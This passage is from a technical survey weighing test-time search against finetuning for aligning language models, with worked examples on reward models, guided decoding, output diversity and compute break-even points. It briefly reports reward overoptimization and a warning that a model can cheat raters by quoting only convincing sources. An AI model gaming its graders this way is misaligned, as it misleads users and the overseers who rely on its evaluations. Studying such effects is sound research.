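Dubois and colleagues mainly wanted to replace human annotators with cheaper simulated ones. This led them to vary the reward while keeping the task the same, which is unusual and valuable for this question.

One simulated judge was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but it was far more consistent, with a variability of 0.1 against 0.35 for people. The other judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, which brought the variability to 0.43.

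With human judgments and with the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, the usual sign of reward overoptimization. With the noisy pool, PPO finished at 46.8% and best-of-1,024 at 45.0%, a difference within the margin of error. With GPT-4 alone, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO.

This supports Shen and colleagues' claim better than their own figures for human values do. Search did better when the judge was consistent, and training matched or beat search when the judge was noisy. The result also fits training's modest theoretical advantage when errors are random.

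But the experiment varied how consistent the preferences were, not how verifiable they were. GPT-4's preferences are no easier to check than a crowdworker's. GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so people might not share its preference for the best-of-1,024 answers. And the pattern comes from one small model and one training method.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Best-of-N only needs scores for finished answers, which preference models are trained to give. Search within an answer also needs scores for unfinished ones. In a reply about the brother's debt, a preference model trained only on complete replies may score the opening "He may simply have forgotten" as if it were the whole reply, and rank it below one that sounds finished, such as "Just let it go."

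Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use such a model on unfinished text anyway. For each of the k most probable next tokens v, their method computes

s(v) = LM(v | x) + w · r(x, v),

where x is the text so far, LM is the language model's own score for the token, r is the reward model's score for the text with v added, and w is a weight. The simplest version takes the token with the highest total. Raising w increased the reward of the finished answers up to a point and then reduced it, even though the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward. Scores that predicted the final reward well should not have had this effect.

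Developers could instead have the model finish the answer from every candidate token and score the results, but this takes a great deal of extra generation. Some methods train a separate value function for partial answers. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid both by giving the reward model itself the form of a language model:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

They train π_r on ordinary preference pairs so that the preferred answer gets the higher total. Every token then has its own score, and the system samples the next one with probability proportional to

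π_base(yₜ | …) · π_r(yₜ | …)^(1/β).

Suppose the unchanged model π_base would advise the user to "confront" her brother with probability 0.6 and to "ask" him with probability 0.4, while π_r gives these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the combined probability of "ask" is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. With β = 0.5, the reward model has more weight and the probability of "ask" rises to 91%. Generating each token takes one pass through each model, so the system doesn't have to write several answers.

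Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express any preference that an ordinary reward model can. But the proof concerns whole answers, while the sampling rule rescales the probabilities at every token. The rule is therefore an approximation, for the same reason that low-temperature sampling differs from power sampling.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, take their partial scores from two small models, one before DPO and one after:

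score(y′) = log π_tuned(y′ | x) − log π_untuned(y′ | x).

If the tuned model were exactly the best policy π*, this score would be proportional to how much the partial answer y′ had raised the expected final reward. It would then be a value, as in the better mathematics scorers. Zhou and colleagues use these scores to guide a beam search in which a large model writes the text in short chunks.

The best settings depended on the task. For continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it was best to keep one path and choose often. Summaries of Reddit posts were better with eight paths and medium-length chunks. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that partial scores are more reliable for sentiment, where changing "hate" to "love" can largely change the tone. Advice about a family debt is surely closer to the summaries, or even harder to score partway through.

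### Guided decoding against finetuning

GenARM and weak-to-strong search both need a finetuned guide, so neither avoids training. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM matched DPO, but this compares two uses of similar training, because GenARM's loss is essentially the DPO loss without the reference model. DPO changes the model that answers, while GenARM leaves that model unchanged and uses a second model to influence each token. They think GenARM's main attraction is that a 7-billion-parameter guide can steer a 70-billion-parameter model that would be too expensive to finetune.

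The guide's relation to the grader varies a good deal between studies:

| Study and test | Result of guidance | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues, assistant conversations | Average reward up 19.56% | The reward model that guided decoding |
| Khanov and colleagues, 300 of the same prompts | Preferred or tied 64.33% of the time | GPT-4, separate from the guide |
| Zhou and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Nearly equal to finetuning the large model | The reward model that labelled the guide's training pairs |
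| Zhou and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct up from 34.4% to 37.9% | GPT-4 Turbo, separate from the guide |

The first result is the weakest, because it shows only that guidance raised the score it was designed to raise. The second uses a separate grader but counts ties as successes. If 29% of the comparisons were ties, the guided answers won no more often than they lost.

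The summary test is the closest to a controlled comparison because both methods learned from the reward model that graded the final summaries. Zhou and colleagues treated this model as the true judge, had it label preference pairs, and used DPO on those pairs to train either a tiny GPT-2 guide or the large model. Search with the tiny guide almost matched direct finetuning and clearly beat best-of-16 with the same guide. So for this subjective quality, training did slightly more than search.

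The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, is notable because the guides won only about 10% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues couldn't reproduce the training of these ready-made guides, so they have no finetuned large model for comparison.

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts speculative sampling to align a large model using a small one. In ordinary speculative sampling, the small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, which saves time without changing the large model's output distribution. Li and colleagues train the small model with DPO and change the acceptance rule so that, if the small model is ideal, the output follows π*.

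With Llama-3-8B as the large model, this raised the average reward on assistant conversations from 5.63 to 6.14. Best-of-10 reached 6.37 but took 58.0 seconds per answer instead of 10.7. A separate reward model graded the answers, but it was trained on the same preference dataset as the drafter.

Their results for two older OPT models look better for the method, but one baseline casts doubt on them. Ordinary speculative sampling should score the same as the large model alone, but it scored 2.00 instead of 3.21 with the smaller model and 3.85 instead of 3.13 with the larger one. Errors of that size could account for most of the reported gains of 0.67 and 0.93. The main comparison also leaves out a finetuned version of the large model, so it can't show how much quality the shortcut loses.

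*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) continues the work on guided decoding and still uses ARGS and best-of-N as baselines. A new decoding rule would help less in choosing between search and training than a test like the one on summaries, with people instead of a reward model as the final judges.

### Two ways of training on the same ratings

The crowdworkers' verdicts on PPO and expert iteration suggested that the choice of training method matters a great deal. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide a more recent example in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then finetuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity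 and emotional-awareness ratings, once with DPO and once with GRPO.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO's effect was about eight times as large on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time. The training data came from human ratings, so neither method had learned from the grader.

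In mathematics the order was reversed. In separate studies, GRPO with an answer key gained about ten times as much as offline DPO. A likely reason for the difference is that GRPO has to score newly generated answers. Any new solution to a mathematics problem can be checked against an answer key, but new advice has no ratings, so GRPO needs a reward that generalises from the existing ones, of which there were only 5,475 per quality. DPO can learn directly from the rated answers.

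This result doesn't show that DPO is the best method for subjective rewards in general. In Dubois and colleagues' simulation, DPO and PPO had the same win rate, and Swamy and colleagues found that DPO on fresh summaries beat DPO on fixed pairs. But the difference between DPO and GRPO here is larger than most of the differences between search and training in this literature. A team that compared search only with GRPO might have concluded that training hardly works for human values.

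Ali and colleagues' results also bear on the other half of Shen and colleagues' claim, that subjective qualities benefit from training on several objectives at once. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, clearly more than the 0.159 from training on both qualities. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the combined training did. The two qualities evidently share something inside the model, as the idea of representation shaping suggests. But adding emotional awareness as a second objective made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

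### When users want different things

Subjective rewards are difficult largely because people have different standards. In a study by Ali and colleagues, when several participants rated the same answer, their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's.

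Training has to turn these opinions into one set of weights for everyone, and the method of combining them matters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Averaging reduced it by 0.229 even though, like the majority vote, it leaves only one rating per answer. The majority vote therefore probably did worse because it discarded the minority's judgment rather than because it left less data.

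Search and guided decoding can treat users differently. GenARM trains one reward model for each quality and combines them with weights αᵢ that a user or developer can set:

π_base(yₜ | …) · ∏ᵢ π_r⁽ⁱ⁾(yₜ | …)^(αᵢ/β).

Suppose the unchanged model is equally likely to advise the user to "ask" her brother or to "wait". A reward model for candour gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and one for tact gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 1 and weights of 0.8 on candour and 0.2 on tact, the probability of "ask" is 72%. With the weights reversed, it is 40%. Changing the weights takes no training, whereas PPO or DPO for a fixed mix of objectives needs a new run for each mix.

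GenARM has to run a separate reward model for every quality. *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. *UniARM* (2026) describes PARM as combining parts of the reward model's parameters according to those preferences, whereas GenARM combines the outputs of separate models.

Other methods besides search can offer such a choice. Shen and colleagues' multi-head model also lets users change the weights after training, although its heads were so similar that changing the weights had little effect in mathematics. Prompts can too. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) gave models a profile of a group's values and asked them to predict the group's survey answers. For one model, Phi-4, the profile raised accuracy on questions grouped by religion from 44.5% to 57.4%.

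The case for search is therefore strongest when preferences differ in ways that a short prompt can't convey and the developer already has a good scorer for each set of preferences. Best-of-N with a scorer trained on everyone's pooled ratings gives the majority's favourite answer even to users in the minority, just as a policy trained on those ratings would.

### When no scorer is running

A trained model keeps its new behaviour wherever someone runs it, while search improves only the answers that pass through the scorer. If a developer publishes only the weights, turns the scorer off to save time, or uses the model in another program that doesn't call the scorer, users get the reference model's ordinary answers.

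Losing the benefit of search on some requests may be tolerable for a quality like engagement, but it matters more for a standard that every answer should meet. Suppose 2% of a model's ordinary replies are abusive. With an excellent scorer, best-of-16 would almost never return an abusive reply, since all 16 would have to be abusive. If 5% of requests bypass the scorer, about 1 request in 1,000 gets an abusive reply. Training that halved the rate everywhere would leave 1 in 100, so search is better with these numbers. But if half of all requests bypassed the scorer, the two methods would do equally well, and search would offer no protection in a published model.

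Training makes behaviour more uniform but doesn't guarantee uniformity, as the toxicity experiments showed. Developers who can't control how people will use their model still have little choice but to train it, because they can't assume that anyone else will run their scorer.

### Judgments that are easier to check

If search works best with dependable scores, developers might improve it by making subjective rewards more checkable, for example by asking for comparisons instead of ratings. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate how strongly texts expressed a value, from −10 to 10, and then rank the texts against each other. The models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value, with a sign-flip rate of 48% for ratings and 29% for scores derived from rankings. Rankings also matched human labels better, putting pairs of texts in the right order 84.2% of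 the time, compared with 77.4% for ratings.

However, steadier labels also help training. Dubois and colleagues trained PPO models on simulated preferences and had people grade the results. The model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50% of the time, and the one trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43%, about the same as the starting model. They did not run the same test for best-of-N.

Rubrics also make judgments easier to check, but a good rubric, like a mathematics answer key, is easier to supply in advance. Developers can pay experts to write rubrics for a few thousand training prompts. When a user asks something new, a model has to write the rubric itself and may choose the wrong criteria. Rubrics written for individual prompts are therefore better suited to training, while a general rubric that fits every prompt can serve both training and search.

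A reward model can also use more computation on each judgment, for example by writing a critique before scoring or by judging several times. The developer does this extra computation once, during training, but search repeats it for every candidate answer to every user. Buvanesh and colleagues found that repeated judging leaves most systematic errors in place, so a reward model that overrates flattery will probably still overrate it after twenty attempts.

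Evidence inside the answer is more promising for search. Nakano and colleagues required their model to quote sources, because raters find it much easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. The scorer can use these quotations too, because the model supplies them even for a user's new question, which has no answer key or expert's rubric. The quotations may have contributed to search's success in that study, though nobody tested their effect separately. Nakano and colleagues also warn that a model can cheat by picking sources that a rater will find convincing and leaving out those that contradict its answer.

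## Should training come before search, and does a trained model gain less from it?

A team can also use both methods, usually by finetuning the policy first and then searching among its answers. In the MAHALO study, the gains from finetuning and search largely added up for helpfulness and honesty, but in mathematics search reached about 80% accuracy with or without finetuning. Finetuning helps a later search by making good answers more common, but it also tends to make answers more alike, so each extra sample is less likely to add anything new.

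### Two models with different kinds of success

Suppose an *even* model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a *split* model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the split model solves 50% of them and the even model 30%. Extra attempts don't improve the split model's score, but with a perfect selector the even model reaches 51% with two attempts, 76% with four and about 94% with eight (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94).

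An imperfect selector can restore the split model's lead. If the system samples until a scorer accepts an answer, the even model's odds of being correct, initially 3 to 7, are multiplied by the ratio of the scorer's acceptance rate for correct answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The even model therefore beats the split model only if that ratio exceeds 7/3. A scorer that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the even model's accuracy from 30% to 56%. If the scorer instead accepts 50% of wrong answers, accuracy reaches only 44%.

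Training doesn't have to produce a split model. If it raised the even model's success rate to 60% on every problem, eight samples with a perfect selector would solve 99.9% of them. How training affects search depends on which problems it improves and whether it makes others worse.

Most measures of diversity don't show this directly because they compare the texts of answers. A model that always solves the seating problem by subtracting 48 from 120 has no variety on that problem, but variety wouldn't help, since it already solves the problem every time.

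### How much variety does training remove?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. Another, Instruct, continued from the first Think model with examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised finetuning or DPO.

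| Line of models | Change in supervised finetuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Imitating two teachers removed far more variety than reinforcement learning did, so the training data matter as well as the method. But on GSM8K, reinforcement learning still removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line.

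Two choices affect these figures. For Think models, the team compared only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them, so different routes to similar answers counted as little variety. They also sampled every model at the same fairly low temperature. The base model's recommended temperature is higher, so the figures probably understate how much variety that model started with.

The losses of variety were especially large on subjective tasks. On PRISM, which covers contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. In story writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63%, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Search after training therefore chooses among stories that are much better but less varied.

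In mathematics, a model can lose variety without solving fewer problems. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that every model solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. With one attempt, the base model solved 56% and Think solved 93%. A perfect selector could therefore add about 40 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but at most about 4 to Think's. The trained model gains less from search here mainly because it already solves most of the problems in one attempt.

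Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, similarly reports that variety and coverage do not always change together. Correct GSM8K solutions from GRPO were 15% less varied in wording, but neither GRPO nor RFT, the other training method compared, consistently solved more problems with 8 or 32 attempts. On a hard subset of MATH, the GRPO model covered about as many problems as the model it started from, while the RFT model covered significantly fewer.

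Training may also reduce variety least on hard problems, where search needs it most. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that GRPO lowered all three measures of variety among correct solutions on all six mathematics sets. But one measure fell by 35% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and by only 8% on OlympiadBench's olympiad problems. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found the largest losses on easy tasks with one dominant method.

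Coverage does sometimes fall, as Yue and colleagues found when models were given hundreds of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes this to training for too long. Most updates no longer help the model solve new problems but still narrow the range of its answers. Single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems largely stopped improving after the first few passes through the data, even as success on the training problems kept rising. A team that plans to search could stop training at that point and lose little single-attempt accuracy.

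Another remedy is to add a planning stage that coordinates the attempts before the model starts solving the problem, as *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) describes. This could restore some variety without retraining, but a plan can't help if the model can't carry out the alternative approaches.

### Training with the search in mind

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an increase in success from 0 to 10% on one problem as much as an increase from 90% to 100% on another. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, the first raises the chance of solving the problem by 57 percentage points, while the second adds almost nothing. In general, the benefit of a small increase in the success rate p is proportional to

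d/dp [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹,

where k is the number of attempts. Training for k attempts should therefore put most of its effort into problems the model rarely solves.

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) were early to build this into finetuning. Their methods reward the policy for the answer that best-of-N would return instead of for each answer separately. They tested these methods on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the smaller model, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of HumanEval programming problems solved within 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%, while the best of their methods raised it to 67.1%. On MATH, another of their methods raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%.

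Those figures assume a perfect selector. With a learned scorer, best-of-32 accuracy on MATH was 26.8% before training, so the scorer failed to pick a correct solution for more than half of the problems where the model had written one. Training with that same scorer in the loop raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8% and single-attempt accuracy from 22% to 26%. Search added 4.8 percentage points both before and after training, which shows that a trained model doesn't necessarily gain less from search.

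Policies that Chow and colleagues trained with the true reward solved more problems within 32 attempts but improved much less when the learned scorer chose the answer. The policy they trained with the learned scorer did best with that scorer but didn't solve significantly more problems. A team therefore has to decide whether it is training for a nearly perfect scorer, such as a good set of unit tests, or for a particular imperfect one.

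Raising the sampling temperature, which makes samples more varied, helped the Gemma models solve more problems when they had many attempts and a perfect selector. With the learned scorer, a higher temperature generally lowered accuracy, and more so as the number of samples N grew, because the extra samples included more bad answers that the scorer overrated.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, applied the same idea to preferences. For each prompt, they sampled 100 replies from the reference model and replaced a reply's reward with a *calibrated* reward u, the fraction of those 100 replies that it beat. They then trained the policy for best-of-4 using PPO, with e¹⁰ᵘ as the reward. Improving a reply from the 50th to the 90th percentile raises u over four times as much as improving it from the 90th to the 99th. With e¹⁰ᵘ, the second improvement raises the reward about one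 and a half times as much as the first, which suits best-of-4, where only one of the four replies has to be excellent.

The resulting policies won up to 3% more best-of-4 comparisons on helpfulness than the best competing method, and up to 8% more on summaries. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the 3% is hard to interpret. Balashankar and colleagues also reversed the transformation to protect against an attacker who tries several times and keeps the most harmful reply. The policy trained this way won up to 5% more comparisons on the worst of N replies.

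Later work makes such training easier to add to existing methods. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, proved that KL-penalised training for k attempts has the same solution as ordinary training with each problem's reward multiplied by

k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹,

where p* is the model's success rate on that problem after training. With β = 0.2, ordinary training would raise a 50% success rate to 99%, but training for eight attempts would raise it only to 54%. A 5% success rate would rise to 34% instead of 89%. That is already enough to solve the problem 96% of the time in eight attempts. The cost is much lower accuracy for anyone who samples only once.

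The ordinary solution also multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so in theory it should never make a problem harder to solve. If a trained model does stop solving some problems it could solve before, the cause must lie outside this formula. One possible cause is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training that improves it on easy problems can make it worse on hard ones.

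Matrenok and colleagues estimate each problem's starting success rate once, from samples of the reference model, and then adjust either that problem's reward or its KL penalty. Adjusting the penalty also works for DPO, the method in the MAHALO study. They report that training with one answer at a time matched a method that needs groups of k answers, while using a fraction of the compute. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also derives training losses for several test-time strategies, including best-of-N.

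Matching k to the planned number of samples may be unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy to maximise log p instead of p. The derivative of log p is 1/p, which equals the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ over all k, so this objective combines the objectives for every number of attempts k, each with weight 1/k. For every k in the paper's own tests, it beat a method that trains directly for k attempts.

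### When the policy changes but its PRM doesn't

Finetuning the policy can also make an existing process reward model (PRM) less accurate, because it changes both how the policy writes and how likely the policy is to recover from a mistake.

In the seating problem, the incomplete step "4! = 24" had a soft label of 0.125, because the policy corrected it in one of eight completions. If the policy corrects it in six of eight after training, the step's value rises to 0.75. A PRM trained on the old labels still scores it near 0.125, so a step-level search will probably discard a path that the new policy would usually finish correctly.

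The remaining mistakes may also be harder to detect. If training has removed the errors that the PRM recognises, a larger share of the wrong solutions will contain errors it misses. Wang et al. and Snell et al. saw PRMs perform poorly on solutions from a different policy, but those policies came from different models. It is less clear how much finetuning alone reduces the PRM's accuracy, and this probably depends on how much the policy has changed. The most direct remedy is to retrain the PRM on solutions sampled from the finetuned policy.

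### Taking the scorer from training

Reinforcement learning can also train the PRM and the policy together. In *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a network learns to distinguish steps in correct solutions, which the policy wrote earlier, from steps that the policy is writing now. The reward for a step simplifies to

r = f − log π,

where f is the network's score and π is the policy's probability of writing the step. A step earns the most if it is typical of correct solutions but the current policy rarely writes it. The policy learns from this reward and, through GRPO, from whether its final answers are correct. When training ends, the same reward serves as the PRM for search, and nobody has had to label individual steps.

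Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 mathematics and programming questions. Its average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9% to 57.5%, about level with GPT-4o's 57.0%. These are the trained policy's scores without search, so they don't measure how good the reward is as a PRM.

The team tested search on three of the eight benchmarks, all in mathematics. Sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote weighted by the PRM raised the trained policy's average from 55.3% to 61.3%. Across four policies, the new PRM beat two existing PRMs by an average of 2.4% and 1.4%. It also improved answers from models other than the policy it had trained with. But the existing PRMs came from other teams, and at least one used an older base model. Showing that the training reward makes the best PRM would have required comparing it with a PRM trained in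 the ordinary way on the same policy's solutions.

The results also suggest that a trained model gains less from search, though training first was still clearly worthwhile. Without search, the untrained model averaged 40.8% on the three benchmarks. The team reports that the trained policy with its own PRM did 11% better than the untrained model with one of the older PRMs. If that means percentage points, search raised the untrained model to about 50%, a gain of 9 or 10 points, compared with 6 for the trained policy. Much of the difference arises because the trained model had fewer errors left to fix, since search removed about 16% of the untrained model's errors and 13% of the trained model's.

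Using the same reward for training and search can compound its errors, because search can select the same mistakes that training has already made more common. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers were overrated, best-of-16 returned an overrated answer 15% of the time. If training on that scorer had raised their share to 5%, best-of-16 would return one 56% of the time. Jin and colleagues keep updating their reward as the policy changes, which should help, but this protection is missing when the preference model is frozen.

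### What DPO leaves for decoding

For subjective qualities, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* also takes its scorer from training. It scores each possible next token by the ratio π_DPO / π_ref, after removing tokens less than a tenth as probable as the trained model's most likely token. Suppose DPO lowers the probability of advising the user to "wait" from 0.60 to 0.55, raises "ask" from 0.30 to 0.40, and raises "sue" from 0.001 to 0.004. Ordinary decoding would still choose "wait". "Sue" has the highest ratio, but the filter removes it, so the method chooses "ask".

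Berdoz and colleagues had 40 people compare answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The participants preferred the method's answers to the DPO model's ordinary ones 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 answers 73.5% of the time. On the same preference data, a reward model had scored the method's answers above ordinary DPO answers 72% of the time, so the automatic scores probably overstate the gain over ordinary answers.

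The team also varied how thoroughly DPO changed the model. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a further set trained all the weights. For the same Llama model, average rewards were as follows:

| Preference data | Ordinary answers, LoRA | Ordinary answers, all weights | New decoding, LoRA | New decoding, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.68 | 1.04 | 2.21 | 1.59 |
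| Argilla | 2.48 | 3.64 | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 4.54 | 4.91 | 7.28 | 6.26 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.83 | 0.18 | −0.97 | 0.29 |
| Skywork | 8.45 | 11.5 | 13.71 | 13.4 |
| Nectar | 1.45 | 2.46 | 3.63 | 3.45 |

Training all the weights improved ordinary answers on every dataset. Berdoz and colleagues explain that this training puts more of the preference signal into the model's behaviour and leaves less for decoding to use. But on five of the six datasets, it also led to slightly or clearly lower final results with the new decoding. A team that chose the training method by its ordinary answers would have picked the worse one for this kind of decoding, at least as measured by the reward models.

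How well the method works also depends on how the model was trained. Its results were mixed with PPO-trained models. The team attributes this to PPO optimising the policy directly and not preserving the gap that the method relies on.

Search can also come first, with better decoding producing the training data. Berdoz and colleagues paired answers from their method with the DPO model's ordinary samples and ran DPO again on those pairs. On UltraFeedback, the retrained model's ordinary answers beat the original DPO model's 62% of the time after one round but only 50% after two, so the second round undid the gain.

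### When the usual order is justified

Training first has the best support when the reference model rarely writes a good answer, when the system can draw only a few samples, or when the scorer is weak. In all three cases, search can't make up for a poor set of candidates. Support for training first is also strong if developers design the training with the search in mind or update the scorer afterwards. In Jin and colleagues' results, for example, search still improved a policy that training had already made much better.

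Training before search is only a habit when a team chooses the model with the best single-attempt accuracy and assumes it will also be best after search. That assumption is riskiest in programming with good unit tests and many attempts, where only one attempt per problem needs to succeed. In Chow and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made this kind of search slightly worse. Teams also act out of habit when they keep an old PRM after substantial finetuning without checking it on the new policy's solutions.

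Developers can test whether training before search helps by saving versions of the model before, during and after training, and running the search on each with the scorer and number of samples they plan to use. A separate grader should then mark the selected answers. If an earlier version gets better marks, the later training harmed the search more, by reducing the variety of candidates or the scorer's accuracy, than it helped by improving the candidates.

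## When does cost decide the choice?

A team pays for finetuning once, but it pays for search again with every query. If both methods give equally good answers, the cheaper one depends on how many queries the model will handle. Training becomes cheaper after

n* = C_train / Δc

queries, where C_train is the cost of the training run and Δc is the extra cost of search per query. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to choose between a small model and a large one, and likewise requires the two to be equally good.

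### The break-even number

At two operations per parameter for each token written or read, a policy with 7 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Search with five candidates and a scorer of the same size uses ten times as many, because the policy writes five answers and the scorer reads all five. The finetuned policy writes only one answer, so search uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ more operations per query. After about 79,000 queries, these extra operations exceed those of a 10¹⁹-operation training run.

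If training takes six operations per parameter for each token, the count also used in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), 10¹⁹ operations would cover some 240 million tokens. But training can also require generating the data. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 360,000 mathematics solutions to find their training pairs. At 1,000 tokens each, generating those solutions would alone take 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

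The result is sensitive to how the team searches and to what training does to the length of answers:

| What changes | Extra operations per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (five candidates, scorer of equal size) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 79,000 |
| A majority vote replaces the scorer | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 179,000 |
| The scorer writes 1,000 tokens of analysis per candidate | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 51,000 |
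| The system samples 64 candidates | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5,600 |
| The finetuned policy's answers are three times as long | 9.8 × 10¹³ | 102,000 |

If training made the answers ten times as long, as training to reason at length might, there would be no saving to offset the cost of training.

The calculation also assumes that someone has already trained the scorer. If the team has to train it, search also requires 4 × 10¹⁸ operations upfront, and the break-even number falls to about 48,000. The assumption of equal quality is the most likely to fail. In the MAHALO study, search reached 79.9% in mathematics and training reached 73.5%, so the formula would show only when training, though less accurate, began to use less computation than search.

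A service with 10,000 queries a day would pass 79,000 in eight days. A tutor for a school where 100 students each ask five questions a day would take 158 school days to reach that number. That is most of a school year, and by then the team might want to replace the underlying model and start again.

Few teams know in advance how many queries they will get. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* distinguishes the expected saving from the chance of saving anything. Suppose a new tutor has a 90% chance of attracting 20,000 queries and a 10% chance of attracting 2 million. The average is 218,000, so training saves compute on average, but nine times in ten it uses more compute than it saves. A team that can't absorb that loss could start with search and train once the queries arrive.

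Besides computation, finetuning can require upfront spending on data. *ML-Agent* (2025) gives the costs of preparing a 7-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks. The total was $322.81, including $214.47 for collecting example runs from a stronger model and $29.14 for reinforcement learning. The savings over prompting other models to do the same work typically covered this total within a few thousand runs.

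### Delay, memory and a scorer that has to stay on

Counting operations overstates how much longer users wait, because hardware can generate several candidates at once. By the count above, using five candidates and a scorer the same size as the generator takes ten times the operations of a single answer. Shen and colleagues used a scorer of that size in mathematics, and their guided decoding took about four times as long as ordinary sampling.

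*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) estimates that computation optimised for a fast response can cost roughly ten times as much as computation that can wait. The higher price applies to search, because a user is waiting for the answer, but not to training. At that price, the break-even number in the main example falls from 79,000 to 7,900. If users will ask several questions about one document, the model can reduce the cost of search by working on the document before they ask. In the same paper, this cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten questions per document.

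Step-by-step search adds a further delay because the policy can't continue until the scorer has scored the latest step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats the interval between scores as a setting to tune. Frequent scoring stops the policy from finishing hopeless solutions but adds work for the scorer.

The scorer also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes for its weights, so a scorer of the same size doubles that, and each open candidate needs its own cache. In image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) measured one scorer that took 14 milliseconds and 1.6 gigabytes per image and another that took 500 milliseconds and 15.3 gigabytes. A scorer has to stay loaded between requests, and if it fails, the service must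 either stop or return answers without selecting among them. For a small service, these fixed requirements may matter more than the number of operations.

Some teams may prefer to train less and search more. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) proposes stopping training early and using the saved compute to sample extra answers. If the extra sampling raises the compute per answer to only 1.2 times the original, the saving covers the increase for 54 to 72 trillion tokens of use. Sampling five candidates and scoring them with a model the same size as the generator takes ten times the original compute, so the same saving would cover only 1/45 as many tokens.

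### What a training budget buys

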